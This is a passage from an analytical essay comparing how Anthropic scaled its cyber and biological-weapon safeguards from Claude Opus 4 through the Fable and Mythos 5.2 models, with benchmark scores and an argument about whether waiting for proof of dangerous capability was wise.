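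Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in November with version 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same reason for safeguards in both fields: the model is capable enough for someone to misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous biological weapons.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
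|---|---|---|---|
| Finding in cyber | No catastrophic skills | Finds and exploits zero-days in major systems | Capable enough for wide-reaching attacks |
| Finding in biology | Threshold not ruled out | Unclear whether it passes the lower threshold | Capable enough to help build dangerous weapons |
| Cyber safeguards | Refusals and monitoring | Restricted access and monitoring | Many flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 |
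| Biology safeguards | Classifiers that block | Improved classifiers that block | Many flagged requests go to Claude Opus 5 |
| Who can get fewer restrictions | Approved organisations, in biology | Glasswing partners, in cyber | Verified security teams and life scientists |

Security teams apply through one verification programme, which can give them access to Mythos 5.2, and life scientists apply through another. By November, customers without verification faced similar barriers in both fields. The cyber barrier may be slightly higher, because flagged cyber requests go to an older model than flagged biology requests do.

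The safeguards seem to do little harm to work outside the restricted fields. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards caused more trouble within biology, where Anthropic had to change Fable 5's safeguards to substantially reduce false alarms. This weakens the claim that filters can be narrow in biology and cause trouble only in cyber.

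Other developers had also tightened their cyber protections, as OpenAI did for Astra and Google DeepMind did for its Gemini 3 models.

The skills behind these decisions were still improving quickly. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the test of planning a multi-stage attack. By November, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT‑6 Cyber scored 61%. Each company's models faced different tasks, so the gap between these two scores means little.

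CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was slowing down again, putting off its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

### Whether the order of caution changed

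In April 2026, Anthropic responded more strongly to cyber risk than to biological risk, reversing the earlier order. It held a model back from the public because of cyber risk, although its findings on biological risk would have allowed a release with classifiers. By November, the response to the two risks was roughly equal for ordinary customers, but the delay announced that month was again about hacking.

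Anthropic's standard of evidence for acting changed less. It protected models against biological misuse for a year and a half without establishing that they had crossed its threshold, but it took its strictest cyber measures only after a model had found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI's standard changed more, as from February 2026 it added cyber safeguards on the grounds that it could not rule out danger.

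Anthropic's written policy is still clearly stricter on biological risk than on cyber risk, with two thresholds and a promise of lasting protection for biology. The company's cyber protections are now strong in practice, but it could reverse the decisions they depend on without amending the policy.

### Whether it was right to wait

Mythos Preview is good evidence for the view that Anthropic was right to wait. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If the company had put strict cyber safeguards on its models in 2025, it would have hindered programmers and security staff for a year to guard against an ability those models barely had. Instead, it waited until the ability appeared, noticed it during testing and kept the model from the public. This followed its 2025 policy, which had promised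 to consider tiered access or a phased release for such a model.

Waiting for proof also makes more sense for cyber risk than for biological risk, because proof is easier to get. A developer that waited for equally clear proof in biology might have to wait for an attack.

The case against waiting for models to reach Mythos Preview's level of ability begins with the attacks of 2025, when a criminal and a group of spies used much weaker Claude models against real organisations. Those models could do damage without writing sophisticated exploits, so waiting meant accepting the more ordinary harms that came first.

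The speed of the change is another reason to doubt that waiting was wise. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and such improvements can produce a sudden jump in complete attacks. If an attack has k steps, and a model succeeds at each with probability s, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability:

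sᵏ

The table uses an invented attack with six steps.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 53% |

A developer that looks only at complete attacks would see almost no successes at first and then many, even if the model had improved steadily. Anthropic's results partly fit this pattern. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Claude Opus 4.6, a large but unsurprising improvement. In the Firefox test, the success rate rose from under 1% to 72%.

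It was at least foreseeable that models' cyber capabilities would keep improving. AISI described Mythos Preview as a step up at a time when cyber performance was "already rapidly improving", and OpenAI had predicted in late 2025 that its own models would soon reach the High capability level. Anthropic would have had months of warning from an early checkpoint based on finding flaws, such as a CyberGym score, but almost none from one based on working exploits.

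Anthropic avoided the worst outcome because it tested the model thoroughly before releasing it. Its 2025 policy required biological tests before release but allowed cyber tests afterwards. The success of April 2026 therefore supports testing for cyber skills before release more than it supports having no cyber threshold. A less careful developer could have followed the same rules, sold the model, and discovered its abilities afterwards.

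The clearest drawback of waiting was a lack of preparation. In 2025, Anthropic had strong biological safeguards ready when it needed them and could release Claude Opus 4 with them. It had no equally strong cyber safeguards ready when it needed them in 2026, and ordinary customers did not get a model of this class until June. Part of that delay was useful because it gave defenders a head start, so not all of it counts against the decision to wait.

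Defenders were not ready either. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", because checking and repairing flaws had become the hard part. Although an earlier threshold could not have made the models of 2025 find these flaws, it could have given Anthropic a reason to start paying people to check reports and help maintainers with repairs a year sooner, when there were far fewer flaws.
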